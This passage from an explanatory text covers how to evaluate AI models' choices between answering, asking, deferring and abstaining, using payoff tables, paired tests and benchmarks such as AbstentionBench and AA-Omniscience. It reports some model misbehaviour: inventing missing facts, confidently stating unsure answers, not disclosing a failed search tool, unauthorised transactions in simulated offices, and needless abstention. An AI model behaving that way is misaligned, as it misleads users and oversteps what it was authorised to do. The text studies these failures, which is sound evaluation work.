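A trained model needs to be tested on requests that were not used to train it. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of requests that the model answers correctly, but the worse of two models can have the higher accuracy.

### Why accuracy can pick the wrong model

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 85 right. Model B answers 70, gets 66 right and says "I don't know" to the other 30. A has the higher accuracy, 85% against 66%. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining scores 0, A scores 85 − 15 × 4 = 25 and B scores 66 − 4 × 4 = 50.

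Coverage and selective risk explain the difference. Coverage is the share of requests a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A has 100% coverage and 15% selective risk, while B has 70% coverage and 5.7% selective risk. A developer needs both numbers because a model can reach zero selective risk by answering only one easy question.

The better model also depends on the penalty for an error:

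| Penalty for an error | Matching threshold | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 85 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 70 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 40 | 54 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 25 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −50 | 30 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −200 | −10 |

Model A does better than the other model until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 1.7. A vet who wants to be 95% sure of an answer would set the penalty at 19, and at that level both models do worse than one that never answers.

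A might still be worth keeping if it comes with a confidence signal. The developer can sort A's answers by confidence and calculate the selective risk for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, which gives a curve instead of a single point. If 68 of A's 70 most confident answers are right, A would score 68 − 2 × 4 = 60 by giving only those 70, and would beat B. That would mean A had a better signal than B but the wrong threshold. The developer should set the threshold on one set of questions and score it on another.

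### Counting each wrong choice

With five possible responses, a model can choose badly in many ways, and some are much worse than others. This table uses the payoffs from the worked example. The "answer" rows assume the model is 98% likely to be right, and the "ask" rows assume three equally likely doses. The "hedge" rows assume the model is 85% likely to be right and the owner can't settle the doubt.

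| Best response | Model's response | At the message desk | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Ask | Asks for a weight the owner has already given | 0.20 |
| Answer | Defer | Sends the nurse a question about chocolate | 0.50 |
| Answer | Abstain | "I don't know" to the same question | 0.90 |
| Ask | Answer | Guesses a dose | 2.88 |
| Ask | Defer | Sends the nurse a message the owner could have completed | 0.15 |
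| Ask | Abstain | "I don't know how much to give her" | 0.55 |
| Hedge | Answer | "Four weeks", with no stated doubt | 0.20 |
| Hedge | Ask | Asks the owner something she can't know | 0.20 |

Suppose two assistants each choose badly in 20 of 200 messages. A single score for "right choices" would give both 90%. But the first asks 18 needless questions and guesses two doses, losing about 9 points, while the second asks two needless questions and guesses 18 doses, losing about 52.

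### Why agreement with staff is a poor test

To fill in such a table, somebody has to decide which response was best for each message, given what the model can see. The staff's own responses can be the wrong standard, because staff may have had more information than the model. In the log of 1,000 dosing messages from earlier, staff answered the 700 for which they had a chart open and asked for the weight in the other 300. A model that never sees a chart should ask for the weight in all 1,000.

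| Policy | Same choice as staff | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 70% | −2.33 |
| Answer 70% of messages and ask in 30%, at random | 58% | −1.47 |
| Always ask | 30% | 0.55 |

Ranking the policies by how often they agree with the staff reverses their correct order. The middle row shows the policy that perfect behaviour cloning produces. It agrees with the staff only 58% of the time, so a developer might respond by pushing it to answer more. Estimates of a new policy's value from the same log have a related problem, since they depend on reasons that the log doesn't record.

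Agreement with human judges is useful if the judges have the same information as the model. For example, a nurse can read only the owner's message and judge whether it leaves out a needed fact. If two nurses working independently agree on 85% of messages, a developer should give little weight to the difference between a model that agrees with them on 84% and one that agrees on 86%. Nurses can't judge whether a model will answer correctly about a particular drug, so the label for a complete message still has to come from the model's measured accuracy.

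### Adding the missing fact

The most direct way to test whether a model guesses, or asks out of habit, is to send it each request twice, once without a fact it needs and once with that fact included. The two messages should otherwise be identical.

| Without the weight | With the weight | Likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks | Gives the right dose | None |
| Asks | Asks | It asks whenever a message mentions doses |
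| Gives a dose | Gives the right dose | It guesses missing facts, like a model that copied staff with charts |
| Gives a dose | Asks | It is reacting to something else, such as the length of the message |

The developer should count pairs, because a model that always asks handles half of the individual messages correctly and none of the pairs.

Two more versions make the test stricter. One changes the weight from 4 kg to 40 kg, so the dose should rise from 20 mg to 200 mg. A model that gives the same dose both times isn't using the weight. The other adds the dog's name instead of her weight, and the model should still ask for the weight. If the model can open charts, some tests should put the weight only in the chart, because a model that learned by copying a receptionist who had no charts may ignore them.

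For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues paired problems from three collections of mathematics and science questions with copies that omit all the text before the final question. Removing all the background makes a question easier to recognise as incomplete than removing a single number would. *TRAPSBench*, the video test described earlier, also uses pairs. In both tests, the right response to the unanswerable version is to abstain, so neither shows whether a model would have asked a useful question.

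### Changing the stated cost

A model that takes the penalties as an input should respond differently when they change. For the dog message, asking is worth 0.55 when the penalty for a question is 0.2, compared with 0.40 for deferring. If the prompt raises that penalty to 0.4, asking is worth only 0.35, so the model should send the message to the nurse. With either penalty, the model should answer a question about chocolate directly.

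The developer can run the same messages under a lower and a higher penalty, then count how often the response changes when it should and how often it changes when it shouldn't. The overall abstention rate isn't enough, because a model could abstain 10% more often under the higher penalty by withholding answers at random.

Several of the experiments described earlier varied the stated penalty, but most of the models barely changed their behavior. The main exception was the model that Berant and colleagues trained.

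### Moving to a new subject

A gate calibrated on questions about dogs needs a new check when the practice starts treating horses, and a small sample is enough. Suppose someone marks 100 answers that the gate released at a threshold of 0.85 and finds 34 wrong, the same error rate that Terven and colleagues' selector had on its second set of questions. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is then about 25% to 43%, well above the 15% that the threshold allows.

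The evidence is mixed on whether a model's ability to abstain carries over to new settings. According to a survey by Wen and colleagues, *R-Tuning* argues that knowing when to refuse doesn't depend on the task, but Feng and colleagues later found that such training carried over poorly to new subjects and models.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a change of subject in its test. The method checks a model's written reasoning for 102 expressions of doubt, such as "impossible to determine", and stops the model when they become too frequent. The developer can then have the system ask the user or abstain. To set the limit, the method runs the model on solvable problems and records the highest frequency of doubt in each attempt. With 99 such problems and a tolerance of 5% for false stops, the limit is the 95th smallest of the 99 values.

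A new solvable problem then has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false stop, provided it resembles the 99. Real users' questions may not resemble them, so the researchers set the limit on one collection of problems and tested it on others, using both solvable problems and versions with something missing. They report that across 12 models the method saved computation on the unsolvable versions without cutting off much good reasoning on the solvable ones, and that the gains were clearest in mathematics. Setting the limit requires no examples of incomplete questions from the new subject, which helps a practice that can't predict what horse owners will leave out.

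### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* is the broadest of these tests. Kirichenko and colleagues started from a shortlist of 82 collections of questions and ended with 20, which contain over 35,000 questions that call for abstention as well as many that don't. They sorted the collections into six situations:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false assumption.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
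- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background leaves out a necessary fact.
- It is unclear what the user wants.

The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention where the model did abstain. A model could get 100% recall by abstaining every time, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified, which was generally high. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so differences of a few points between models may not mean much.

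Results for the 20 models varied widely between collections, from near-perfect abstention recall on a set of questions that nobody can answer to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did no better on average than the version with 8 billion. Higher accuracy didn't reliably help either. More accurate models abstained more on incomplete arithmetic problems but less on questions about events after their training.

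The best-known finding is that recall fell by 24% on average after reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help most. In some replies, the model invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Raising the reasoning limit of one of the two reasoning models from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096 made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

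A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision, in models with and without reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

### Measurements of current models

All the models in that study are now old. Newer figures come mostly from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tool, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. The net score is

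100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions score 0. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the matching confidence threshold for answering is 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully right. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 25% but a selective risk of 14%.

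Artificial Analysis reported that by April 2026 the highest accuracy had risen from 39% to 57%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so the new scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

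One result in the next table comes from a different test, 100Q-Hard, which is Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions. The result is from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the last column applies the message desk's penalty of 4.

| Date and source | Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score if an error costs 4 |
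| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025, Jackson and colleagues | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about 49% | about −10 | about −159 |
| November 2025, Jackson and colleagues | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 | about −89 |
| April 2026, Anthropic's own test | Claude Mythos Preview | 60.1% | about 27% | about 33 | about −48 |
| October 2026, Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about −20 |
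| October 2026, Artificial Analysis | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 40 |

The last two rows repeat the example of models A and B with real systems. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is far better at abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4, Fable 5.1 would score lower than a model that never answers. Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, so the last column shows only how these replies would score.

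A low hallucination rate can also mislead. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but wasn't among the top three on net score. With so few wrong answers, it could have missed the top three only by getting fewer than half of the questions right.

Developers also publish measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. It abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If two models tie when each wrong answer loses one point, the one with fewer wrong answers scores higher under any larger penalty, so a vet would have reason to prefer the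 older model. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) tests Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. Neither measure counts abstentions, so the results don't show whether Astra answered more questions correctly or abstained more often. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Readers can't compare those figures with Artificial Analysis's rates without knowing what the wrong answers were divided by.

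Two of OpenAI's other tests come closer to measuring how well a model chooses its response. In one, the model gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. In the other, models worked in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions, with or without a written policy on when to get the user's approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. So a written rule about when to ask can reduce unauthorised actions, at least when they are as easy to recognise as a purchase. These rates don't measure how often the models asked for approval they didn't need.

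AA-Omniscience can't measure whether a model asks for context when it needs to, because its questions contain everything needed to answer them and a reply that requests more context counts as an abstention. The gains since 2025 therefore show that models know more facts and, in some cases, are better at declining to answer, but we can infer little from them about how a current model would respond to the dog message.

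### How people read a hedge

A hedge can match the model's confidence and still mislead the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, then compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates came closer to that confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

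A practice can run a small version of this test. Suppose 100 replies begin "I think", and 70 of them are right. If owners who read them think, on average, that a reply has an 85% chance of being right, they are overestimating the replies' accuracy by 15 percentage points. The practice should then train the model to use a more doubtful phrase at that level of confidence, or to specify what is uncertain.

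What people do after reading a hedge also matters. In the user study from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, even hedges in exactly the right places only reduced the share of wrong replies that people accepted from 59% to 34%.

This affects the payoffs. The worked example assumed that a hedge reduces the damage from a wrong answer from 4 points to 1. If owners reacted like the people in that study, and the damage fell in proportion to acceptance, a hedged wrong answer would do about 2.3 points of damage. At 85% confidence, hedging would then be worth 0.25 instead of 0.445, which is no more than a direct answer. The model should then pass the message to the nurse.
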